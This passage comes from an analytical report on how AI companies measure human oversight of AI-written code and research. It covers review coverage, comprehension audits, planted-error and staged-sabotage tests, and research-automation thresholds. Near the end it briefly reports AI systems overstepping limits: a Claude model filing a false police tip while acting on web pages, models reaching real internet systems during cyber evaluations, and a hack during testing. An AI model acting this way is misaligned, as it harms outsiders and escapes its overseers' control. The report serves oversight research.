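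Timing matters as well. At Meta, some diffs written by people can go live with human review deferred until later. A late review may still find a bug, but by then other work may depend on the code. To keep all these cases apart, a log could put each merged change in one of five groups:

- Someone other than the person who set the task read it before it merged.
- Only the person who set the task read it before it merged.
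- A person read it only after it merged.
- Only AI systems read it.
- It merged with no review of any kind.

Only changes in the first group count towards coverage in the strict sense. The fourth group is probably large in many companies. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Of these, 47 percent said their organisations rely on agents to review code the same agents wrote, and only 14 percent said their organisations had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools, sponsored the survey.

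### Coverage in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues applied their definition to public AI projects on GitHub in the same paper that proposes auditing whether researchers understand their own work. They covered 2,135 repositories from 224 organisations, of which 179 are AI developers and 45 are larger organisations with notable AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were in use, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026. Each quarter had between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests.

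To find AI-written changes, the researchers searched for signatures that coding tools leave in commits, accounts belonging to agents, and branch names the tools generate. By the second quarter of 2026 they could trace AI use in 17 percent of pull requests, up from 3 percent two quarters earlier. The true share is higher, because some tools leave no traces and some projects erase them when merging changes. The regular contributors they followed submitted a median of 183 percent more code than in early 2024.

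Bodkin and colleagues put 42 accounts in a separate group, which they call fleet operators, because each had merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter. They classify these accounts by volume alone, whether or not there is evidence of AI use.

| | January–March 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage, no detected AI use | 77–78% | 79% |
| Coverage, detected AI use | | 71% |
| Coverage, high-volume accounts | 44–55% | 20% |
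| Human comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | | 1.44 |

Coverage of changes without detected AI use stayed at roughly 80 percent. Coverage of AI-written changes was lower in every month, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. But the gap disappears when Bodkin and colleagues weight projects by number of active core contributors instead of number of pull requests. With that weighting, coverage in June was 78 percent for both groups.

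Weighting review rates by contributors can give a different result from weighting them by changes, because a few busy projects can account for most of the changes. Suppose two projects have ten contributors each. One merges 100 changes and reviews 90, and the other merges 900 and reviews 540. The review rate is 75 percent when weighted by contributors and 63 percent when weighted by changes. Weighting by contributors shows how developers typically treat AI-written code, which is apparently much as they treat any other code. Weighting by changes is more useful for judging whether review is falling behind, because it shows how much of the code that people end up using was reviewed, and an unreviewed change can contain a fault however few people work on the project.

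Review coverage declined most clearly for the high-volume accounts. Part of the decline reflects a changing mix of projects, and in repositories that were active in every quarter, these accounts' coverage fell only to about 40 percent. But their share of merged changes also grew, from 5 percent to 15 percent. Adding up the monthly figures for all three groups gives a total coverage of about 76 percent in early 2024 and 68 percent in June 2026. Without the high-volume accounts, coverage fell only from 77.5 to 77.1 percent. The number of changes merged without human review rose from about 4,000 a month to about 16,000, though the study also included more repositories by then.

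The comment rate fell much more than coverage. By June 2026, the rate on AI-written changes was 36 percent of the early-2024 rate, and the rate on other changes was 46 percent of it. In the monthly figures, a reviewed change without detected AI use had about 370 lines and 1.45 comments in early 2024, and about 600 lines and 1.10 comments in June 2026. Reviewers wrote a quarter fewer comments per change, but the increase in length lowered the comment rate more. AI-written changes received as many comments each as the others but were even longer, at about 770 lines.

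Comments per line can fall even when people read just as carefully. Code authors may use AI to fix small faults before a reviewer sees the code, and the count excludes comments by AI reviewers but includes lines in generated files. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline "suggestive of reduced attention", which seems about right. The comment rate is at best a rough measure of review depth, because someone who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves no comment. Outside the high-volume accounts, only 20 to 26 percent of merged changes received any inline comment from a person.

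AI agents may not be the cause of the decline in review. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers in 103 repositories before and after agents arrived, and compared them with 228 developers in repositories without agent activity. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, so Awan attributes the change to wider trends in software development. This finding is consistent with the drop in comments on changes without detected AI use, although undetected AI use could explain some of both results. Less review per line is a problem whatever the cause, though the cause affects which remedy to choose.

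A count of merged changes also leaves out the work that reviewers rejected. In early 2024, about 75 percent of submitted pull requests merged within eight weeks, compared with 57 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The unmerged requests include some that reviewers rejected, some that their authors abandoned, and some that nobody ever looked at, but the totals don't separate these groups.

### Firms that put more people on review

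Commercial software firms responded differently. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, use records from Jellyfish, a company whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. Firms adopted AI coding agents at different times, so the economists could compare those that had adopted them with those that hadn't yet. The November version of their paper covers 655 firms and about 720,000 engineers. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises its results:

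| After a firm adopts coding agents | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +36% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56% |
| Comments per change | +39% |
| Labour spent on coding | −23% |
| Labour spent on review | +43% |
| Finished tasks | +14%, of borderline significance |

Review labour grew at almost exactly the same rate as the code, so these firms maintained the review effort per line by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Reported bugs per developer did not change significantly. The shortage of reviewers therefore mostly caused delays. Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams rubber-stamp the extra code, but he withdrew the claim after reading the paper.

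This result and the open-source figures, where comments became rarer, can both be true even though they seem to conflict. Chen and Stratton compare firms that have agents with firms that don't, so a decline common to all firms would not show up in their estimate, whereas Bodkin and colleagues report the raw trend. The firms are also unusual, because a company that pays for software to monitor its engineering is probably more disciplined than most, as Woodruff notes. Bug reports are also not the same as outages.

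A firm can cover 44 percent more code by reassigning staff, but the leading AI companies are far beyond the limit of that solution. Reassignment won't cover eight times as much code per engineer, let alone 45 times. Hiring helps only slowly, because new reviewers don't know the code. In 83 percent of the reviews that Chen and Stratton examined, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with the 17 percent they would expect if firms picked reviewers at random.

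Other evidence suggests that people are still holding back much of the extra code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They estimate that successive AI tools together raised the number of commits (saved code edits) by 180 percent but the number of releases by only 30 percent. In the LeadDev survey, 45 percent of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, though the survey's sponsor has an interest in that answer.

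Delay creates pressure to review less. Woodruff reports a simulation by Chen and Stratton in which output rises 58 percent by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and 341 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding does. He points out that a company can speed up review with smaller changes and better tests, or it can approve more changes automatically, and a dashboard of approval times would look the same in both cases. Counting who read each change would show the difference.

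Reviewers have also changed what they look for. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and survey responses from 2,590 others. Seventy-one percent of those asked said that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14 percent disagreed. More than half said they spent more effort checking that a change addressed the right problem. This shift is another possible innocent explanation for fewer comments per line, since one comment about a bad design can be worth more than ten about variable names. But developers also said that fatigue, long pull requests and authors who took little responsibility for AI-written code led to shallow or skipped reviews. A log that records only that a change was reviewed would not distinguish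 a shallow review from one focused on design.

### Letting low-risk changes through

Meta could not keep up by reassigning people. Adams and colleagues report that the share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours was falling, and that in some large groups thousands were waiting. The company built RADAR, a system that decides which changes can go live without a human review. For diffs that AI tools produce, it works roughly as follows:

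1. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, such as open-source code and code that affects financial reporting. Meta accepts diffs only from approved tools. For each standard type of task given to its coding agent, it also requires a record of 60 days without an incident.
2. The Diff Risk Score must fall below a threshold. Trusted task types can pass with any diff in the safest half, and others only in the safest fifth.
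3. A language model reads the code and looks for danger signs such as logic errors or security holes. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every edit belongs to a safe category.
4. The diff goes live after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A diff that fails any step goes to a human reviewer.

When a conventional program makes the same mechanical edit in many places, people approve the program once, and its diffs then skip individual review. Review coverage of this work is close to zero if counted by diff and complete if counted by decision. Counting by decision makes more sense here because the program always makes the same edit. An AI agent may do something different each time, so approving it once would not justify counting all its changes as reviewed.

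RADAR had reviewed about 535,000 diffs when Adams and colleagues wrote, and about 332,000 of them had gone live. Developers undid these diffs a third as often as other diffs, and the diffs caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate. These lower rates don't show that RADAR reviews as well as a person, because it selects the changes least likely to cause trouble. Meta could test whether it does by sending a random sample of eligible diffs to human reviewers and comparing how often each group caused problems.

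The thresholds also need watching. Meta relaxed one from the safest quarter of diffs to the safest half, and RADAR's approval rate reached 60 percent. Even if the written policy stays the same, a threshold that admits the safest half lets through twice as many unread changes when output doubles. If the company recalculates the risk ranking as the code changes, the threshold also admits riskier changes when the average risk rises.

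Anthropic uses a similar scheme for Claude Code, its coding agent. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026, with Addy Osmani and Morgan Westlee Lunt) says the aim is to minimize human review time without increasing reverts or incidents. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, a critical post, the software developer paddo (2026) lists the main layers of review. Claude runs the tests and reviews its own change in a fresh context. Several agents then look for bugs in parallel, and others vote on which findings are real. A separate security review and a final round of automated tests can each block the merge. A classifier then decides how many people must approve the change. According to claudenews (2026), in *When code review starts looking like test infrastructure*, a documentation change needs no human approval and a high-risk change needs two.

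From June to September, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40 percent. An exact doubling and an exact 40 percent fall would still mean a fifth more reverts (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). The share may have fallen because the process improved or, as claudenews suggests, because the team gave its agents safer work. Reverts also depend on someone noticing the fault. A team that reads less of its code will probably notice fewer faults for a while, so a low revert rate is weakest as evidence just after the team cuts back on reading.

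Activity logs could mislead for a similar reason. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. Counting rounds might make it appear to be the most thoroughly reviewed change in the repository, even if nobody at the company had read any of it by morning.

### Whether AI review can replace a human reader

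One objection to these counts is that human reading is the wrong thing to measure, because AI reviewers don't tire and can examine every change in full, while a busy person may skim. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that many pull requests get skimmed, and that 16 percent used to receive substantive comments, compared with 54 percent with AI review. Anthropic's automated reviewer would also have caught an estimated third of the bugs behind past incidents. People had missed all of those bugs, so the estimate is good evidence that AI review finds faults that human review misses.

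Anthropic's one-third figure covers only bugs that human reviewers missed, so it doesn't show that AI review could replace human review. Suppose new code contains 100 bugs, human reviewers catch 70, and an AI reviewer would catch 10 of the 30 they miss. If the AI would also catch 65 of the other 70, it finds 75 on its own and does better than the people. If it would catch only 45 of them, it finds 55 and does worse. The figure is compatible with both cases. In both, people and AI together find 80 bugs, so the figure supports adding AI review to human review.

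More comments don't necessarily mean better review. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,109 pull requests that found substantial noise in the feedback from review agents, and someone has to sort the useful findings from the rest. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume. This may be partly because people with the heaviest loads are the most likely to try AI review, but the result still doesn't support the idea that AI review alone will close the gap.

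A model that reviews its own code can also miss the same bugs it missed when writing it. In paddo's own logs, other models, either from a different company or a different version, reviewed 51 changes that Claude had already passed and found a serious bug in 29 of them. The logs come from one developer, who may have asked for a second review mainly when a change worried him, so 57 percent is not an estimate of how often Claude misses something. Any company could repeat this check at low cost on a random sample of changes.

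AI review is probably good enough for many low-risk changes, and better than approval by a person who hasn't read the change. But companies should record it separately from human review. If they combine the two into one coverage figure, that figure can stay at 100 percent while the number of changes that any person has read falls to zero.

### What the leading companies publish

No leading AI company publishes the share of its research changes that a person reviewed. Bodkin and colleagues examined what Anthropic and OpenAI report about automated research. They found figures on productivity, AI's role, experiments and human interventions, but none on how well staff understand what agents produce. The Claude Code team has disclosed more than most about its process, but its figures are for a product, and they cover how many changes were merged or reverted instead of how many a person read.

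Statements by employees suggest that review coverage at these companies is falling. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher, who posts as roon, wrote that people had still been reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, places Anthropic on the third step of his ladder of AI adoption, where people manage by exception, and says it is moving towards the fourth, where Claude starts most of the agents. These remarks come from enthusiastic users of the tools and may not describe the typical researcher. But they make it unsafe to assume that the companies' private repositories resemble the open-source projects, where people still review about 80 percent of ordinary changes.

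Publishing the figure would reveal little that competitors could use. Each month, a company could give the percentage of merged changes in each of the five groups, with separate rows for training recipes, safety-related code and everything else, without disclosing what any change did or the total number of changes. An outside evaluator could check the percentages by sampling a few hundred changes at random and asking the named reviewers when they had read them. Anthropic's Claude Code team already has a classifier that sorts changes by risk, and its repository records who approved each one, so most of that team's work would be counting the changes in each group.

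## Testing whether reviewers understand the work and catch its errors

Because most changes are sound, it would take a long record of approvals to tell a reviewer who catches every serious fault from one who approves everything unread. If 3 in every 100 changes contain a serious fault, the first reviewer approves 97 and the second approves all 100.

A company that wants to know whether review works therefore has to test it. It can question reviewers about work they accepted, give them work that contains known errors, or later count the errors they missed. Questioning is useful because review depends on understanding the work. Bodkin and colleagues cite a study from 2013, long before coding agents, in which reviewers said their main difficulty was understanding the code change. At that time, most reviewers also wrote code all day, which kept their knowledge current.

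### Evidence that understanding erodes

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 developers learn Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All used Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two short tasks. Half, chosen at random, had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on reading code, finding bugs and the ideas behind the library.

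The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, which employs Tamkin. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference may be due to chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions. Developers without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and probably learned to debug by solving those errors themselves.

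Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| They asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| They had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
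| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| They asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| It wrote the code, and they then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The AI wrote the code in both the top and bottom rows, so the two would look nearly the same in a company's records. Yet the score was 39 percent in the top row and 86 percent in the bottom. The bottom row is only two people, however, and all the developers chose how they worked, so the more curious ones might have scored higher anyway.

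The experiment lasted about an hour and measured how people gain knowledge, so it doesn't show that an expert loses knowledge after a year of supervising agents. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a larger effect than a chat assistant because agents leave people even less to do, but they did not test this.

Other evidence suggests the harm isn't inevitable. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on an unaided test straight afterwards, and still had an advantage a week later. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft, some of whom said they had learned new skills with AI. The students' task was to learn the topic, whereas the developers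 in the Trio experiment were told to finish as fast as they could, which is probably closer to the situation of engineers with a release date.

Several employees of AI companies have described a loss of understanding or ownership of the work, though their accounts are anecdotal. Anthropic quoted an unnamed employee who had written no code for about five months. Another described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". At OpenAI, Daniel Selsam wrote that "human researchers are losing the ability and the will to take true ownership" of research done by models. His colleague roon wrote that staff have little choice but to ask another copy of the model to read what the first one produced.

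Willison (2026) quotes a similar account of a student software team that, after seven or eight weeks, could no longer make simple changes without breaking something. The students blamed messy code. Their coach found that nobody on the team could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that overseeing AI requires a minimum level of understanding. A person above this minimum can look for evidence that an output is wrong, rebuild the reasoning behind it without help, and recognise when the work should stop. Being good at one of these doesn't make up for being bad at another. A person below the minimum can still approve work, which Lin and colleagues call "empty oversight".

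They expect the failure to come suddenly. As long as nothing unusual happens, the AI makes up for what the reviewer no longer knows, and the tests pass. The loss shows when something breaks and the reviewer has to work out which assumption was wrong. A more reliable AI doesn't remove the problem, because people get less practice when errors are rarer.

The paper offers an argument but no measurements, so it doesn't establish where the minimum lies or whether oversight collapses there instead of declining steadily. The answer affects which indicator a company should rely on. If oversight declines steadily, the number of defects will rise with it and give some warning. If it collapses, the defect count may look fine until shortly before a disaster, so the company has to test people while things are still going well. For this reason, Lin and colleagues recommend regular tests without AI, in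 which a software engineer, for example, might have to diagnose a deliberately introduced bug.

### How a comprehension audit works

Bodkin and colleagues develop the idea into an audit with consequences. Auditors pick a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a new training recipe, and study it without telling the team. They then call the people responsible to a meeting, similar to a thesis defence, that lasts up to about ninety minutes. The team gets too little notice to learn the material from scratch. Its organisation proposes who attends, but the auditors check the names against the project's history and can require others to come.

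The contributors may use software, including AI, to find and display their work, but they have to analyse it and answer the questions themselves. Nobody needs to know everything. For each important aspect, at least one person in the room has to be able to answer, to a depth that depends on the topic:

| Topic | Depth expected |
|---|---|
| Design, behaviour of the code, and how the team made its decisions | Thorough understanding |
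| Main findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity |
| Why the trained model behaves as it does | No more than the field knows |

The bottom row deals with the objection that nobody fully understands a large neural network. A researcher has to explain what the training code does and why the team chose it, but not why a model learned something.

The auditors grade what the team understood when it accepted the work. Contributors therefore have to say when an answer relies on something they learned later. The possible results are:

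| Result | Reason | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Adequate answers on everything important | Optional recommendations |
| Conditional pass | A gap in a less critical part, or one left by a departed colleague | A manager must close the gap by a deadline |
| Failure | One critical gap, or weak answers throughout an important part | Development stops, and so does the release of anything that depends on the work |
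| Unable to assess | The meeting did not happen in time | The same restrictions as a failure until it does |

The stop on releases covers internal use as well as products. It stays in force during an appeal and ends when the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its permission to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Bodkin and colleagues want no penalties for individuals, since people who fear for their jobs will hide what they don't know.

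They illustrate the method with a fictional case that Claude Fable drafted and they edited. A team has built software that tries many training settings and automatically promotes the best resulting model for other teams to use. Agents wrote about 70 percent of the code, people reviewed every pull request, and all the tests passed. The team leader explains the design well. An auditor then asks what happens to a training run that stops early, and he says that the software excludes it from the ranking. When the auditor asks to see this in the code, a colleague finds that the software instead fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. The software could therefore have promoted an unfinished model. Nobody knows whether it ever has, and the team fails the audit.

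In a second fictional case, an engineer repeats a benchmark run that gave an odd result and reports only the repeat. His justification is poor, but he knows what he did and can reason about its weaknesses when asked, so the team passes with recommendations. A pass therefore means that people understand their work, which may still be wrong.

### How many audits are enough

Nobody can audit every contribution, so the auditors take a sample. Let f be the share of contributions that would fail. A randomly chosen audit then has a chance of 1 − f of finding nothing wrong, and n independent audits all find nothing with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. To have a probability p of finding at least one failure, the auditors need:

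1 − (1 − f)ⁿ = p

Solving for n gives the number of audits, which they round up:

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − f)

For a 90 percent chance of detection at a failure rate of 5 percent, this is ln 0.10 ÷ ln 0.95, or 44.9, so they need 45 audits. For a 99 percent chance at a failure rate of 25 percent it is 16.01, so they need 17. Bodkin and colleagues give these figures:

| Share that would fail | Audits for 50% detection | Audits for 90% detection | Audits for 99% detection |
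|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Under the formula, the number of audits needed doesn't depend on the total number of contributions. If a company's output grows tenfold, 45 audits still have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 5 percent, whereas reading every change would take about ten times as much work. But at the same failure rate, there would also be ten times as many contributions that nobody properly understands.

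The formula gives the chance of finding at least one failure, and finding one is much easier than measuring the failure rate. If 22 audits in a row find nothing, the true rate could still be as high as 13 percent, because a rate that high produces 22 clean audits about one time in twenty.

The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60 percent of failures, a true failure rate of 10 percent looks like 6 percent, and they need 38 audits instead of 22 for a 90 percent chance of detecting at least one. The calculation assumes that failures are independent as well. Ten audits of one careless team reveal little about the rest of the company, so auditors should spread the random part of the sample across teams.

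When failures are rare, random sampling is slow, and auditors need hints about where to look. Bodkin and colleagues propose five kinds of evidence that could stand in for attention. Four come mostly from the logs of people working with agents:

- how concrete people's instructions are, and whether they defend or revise them
- how often they probe the agent's work and change its course
- how often and for how long they inspect what it produces
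- how complete and accurate the documentation is, and how much of it people revise

The fifth measure is code review itself, including its coverage, delay and comments. Apart from the review figures, almost none of these measures have been tested. Auditors can use them to decide which teams to examine, but stable figures don't show that a team's review is sound. In the fictional case, every pull request was reviewed, and the auditors noticed the team because its output had tripled while comments per line fell.

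### Objections to the audits

No AI company has tried a comprehension audit, so the replies to objections are predictions. One objection is that people will cram. To prevent this, Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice, follow-up questions that nobody can rehearse, and documents produced during the work. Successful cramming does some good because the team then understands its own system, but it makes the sample unrepresentative of the work nobody crammed for. People will still be tempted to cram even without personal penalties, because a failed audit delays their team's release.

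People may also use AI secretly. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the no-AI group used it anyway. In the second, about 25 percent did, despite stricter warnings. They solved the problem by moving to a platform that let them record participants' screens. Cheating should be harder in a live conversation than on a written test, which is a good reason to hold a meeting even though it takes more effort.

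Another objection is that the auditors may not be independent. Internal auditors may be pressured not to delay a release, and external ones may depend on the company for income or access. Bodkin and colleagues propose a board to oversee the auditors, regular rotation, and ideally a legal mandate for audits in which the company can't choose its auditor. They admit that few organisations have the expertise, and that those few mostly depend on voluntary access. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, but neither promise includes testing whether staff understand their work. For now, the proposal answers the objection convincingly only if governments impose the audits.

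For a pilot of 22 audits, Bodkin and colleagues estimate about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or about 45 and 7 hours per audit, excluding onboarding and setting up access. Two full-time auditors could do two audits a week, or about 26 a quarter. That is enough to detect widespread failure, which takes 17 audits, but not a failure rate of 5 percent, which takes 45. The staff time is small for a large company, but auditors who know enough to question its researchers are much harder to find.

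The pilot would not stop any releases. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, with a target of at least 90 percent agreement. If they found no gaps, that could mean the team understands its work or that the audit is too easy. To check, the auditors could question a few capable engineers about a project they had never worked on. If those engineers also passed, the questions would be too easy.

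### Planting known errors

A person can understand a system well and still skim the next change to it. To measure how many errors reviewers catch, a company can put known errors in front of them under controlled conditions. It keeps a list of the errors and makes sure that nobody relies on the work that contains them. The measure is:

detection rate = planted errors caught ÷ errors planted

It should also count how often reviewers reject sound work, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100 percent.

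A company can use the share of planted errors that reviewers catch to roughly estimate how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 percent, and find 30 real errors in the same work. If real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones, the work contained about 50 real errors (30 ÷ 0.6), and about 20 remain. With only 20 planted errors, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, so between 8 and 47 real errors could remain. The company would need to plant many more errors to notice a moderate decline in the detection rate from one quarter to the next.

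Chan and colleagues propose a similar test using staged sabotage, in which an AI system is instructed to subvert the research. They would run it in a sealed copy of the company's working environment and report the percentage of attempts caught for each kind of task. The copy prevents real damage but makes the test less realistic. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the test mostly measures automated oversight. To learn about human reviewers, a company would have to report separately what those reviewers caught.

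Reviewers who know about the test will probably read more carefully. In a 1996 experiment that Bodkin and colleagues cite, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system's advice more thoroughly. This effect is welcome as long as reviewers keep being tested with planted errors, but results from a single announced week would make everyday review look better than it is.

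### Counting the errors that got through

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so a company also needs to track its real errors. In a defect retrospective, the ninth metric on Chan and colleagues' list, the company follows a random sample of AI-produced work over time. The sample would include pull requests, analyses of experiments and records of how someone monitored a training run. For each item, the company records the level of review, how much AI helped the reviewer, and any defects. It then reports the share of items with defects and the time taken to discover them, broken down by level of review and severity.

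Levels of review are hard to compare because a sensible company sends its riskiest changes to its most careful reviewers, so the reviewed changes may have more defects than the unreviewed ones. People also find more defects where they look. The company can address both problems by randomly assigning some changes to a fuller review, then having experts examine a sample from every level with equal care. Chan and colleagues add that existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors, which would make AI work look cleaner than it is.

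The main weakness of retrospectives is delay. Suppose that a company accepts 1,000 changes a month, of which 40 have defects. One month later 20 percent of those defects have come to light, after two months 50 percent, and after three months 80 percent. In October the company cuts back on review, and the number of defective changes doubles to 80. At the end of November its records show:

| Month of acceptance | Actual defects | Known after one month | Known at the end of November |
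|---|---|---|---|
| August | 40 | 8 | 32 |
| September | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| October | 80 | 16 | 16 |

The right-hand column falls from 32 to 16, so quality seems to be improving even though defects have doubled. The one-month column shows the doubling because it compares each month's work at the same age. Even that comparison can fail if people who read less also take longer to notice defects. If only 10 percent of October's defects were found in the first month, the count would be 8, the same as before.

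Even a visible action can take a long time to discover. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Those 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to notice and the time it took to tell anyone. A company should log the two separately because they have different remedies.

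In a second case, most of the delay in discovering a problem passed before anyone looked for it. Three Claude models reached real systems on the internet during cybersecurity evaluations, and the earliest incidents date from April. Anthropic began reviewing the transcripts on July 23 and, that same day, identified suspicious ones and stopped all such evaluations. The earliest evidence had been in its records for at least twelve weeks. Time to discovery therefore depends heavily on how soon someone reads the records, and a company can measure how long they go unread without waiting for an error to surface.

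## Thresholds companies have adopted, and the test of the twofold speedup

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all published thresholds for AI research automation, in policies that they wrote and can change: Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July 8), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). Each company watches for models that could replace its researchers and, separately, for faster AI progress.

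| | Anthropic | OpenAI ("Critical" level) | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing researchers | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost | A model outperforms human research scientists | Models could do all the work of any team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost |
| Speeding up progress | Capabilities improve twice as fast, plausibly because of AI | A generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time, for several months | AI use has made progress substantially faster |
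| Baseline for speed | The rate expected without much AI help, and the fastest sustained rate seen without it | Equivalent progress in 2024 | "Historical rates" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | An internal "governance function" |
| What follows | Work on security, monitoring and alignment, and outside review of risk reports | No further development without sufficient safeguards | Tighter security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

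Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic does not consider its newest public model, Claude Mythos 5.2, close to replacing its researchers, so the speed thresholds matter more for now.

### OpenAI's fivefold test and Google's historical rates

OpenAI's example of a fivefold speedup is making a jump like the one from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. A model reaches OpenAI's lower level, High, when it helps each researcher as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development for a Critical one.

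In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. The new document's risk tiers cover cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. None of these is specifically about research automation, so the fivefold test still came from the 2025 Preparedness Framework at that point.

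An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that the test would trigger too late. At five times the old pace, three years of progress would take 7.2 months (36 ÷ 5), which is about how long "several months" might last. OpenAI also has not specified what counts as a generation or how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. In its report on GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category that no outside evaluator had examined.

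Outsiders have already disputed whether OpenAI has reached a Critical level, though the dispute concerned hacking rather than AI research. After OpenAI models carried out a hack during a cybersecurity test in July, several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models appeared to have crossed the threshold at which OpenAI had pledged to pause development. Under OpenAI's policy, only the company could decide whether they had.

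Google DeepMind's speed threshold doesn't specify how much progress must accelerate or over what period. It also applies only once a model "has been used" to accelerate progress, so Google would cross it after the acceleration had happened. To get some warning, Google sets alert thresholds slightly below each level, and it may use data on its own research speed as well as tests of its models. Google reasonably trusts the data on its research speed because nobody outside the company is likely to try harder to automate AI research than Google does. When it tests whether a model could help build a weapon, by contrast, it has to allow for attackers who try harder than its testers did.

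When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the level itself. If the model still seems far from that level and the risk seems acceptable, Google's response may include moving the alert threshold. A model that reaches the level needs an approved safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before release or high-risk internal use, but Google explicitly exempts further development from this requirement. The framework's section on who makes these decisions is a single paragraph. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent analysis, calls that section thin and criticises the reliance on internal judgment.

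### How Anthropic defines a doubling

In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research centre for AI governance. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor quotes an executive who said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In the policy, Anthropic argues that if one company pauses alone, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace.

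The February version measured a doubling against progress from 2018 to 2024. In April, after readers had asked for clearer language, Anthropic reworded the definition and said that the substance had not significantly changed. Under the July wording, Anthropic has met the speed threshold if two conditions hold:

- **Pace.** Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and at twice the fastest rate it has observed without them over at least three model generations.
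- **Cause.** It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or general productivity. Continuing the trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

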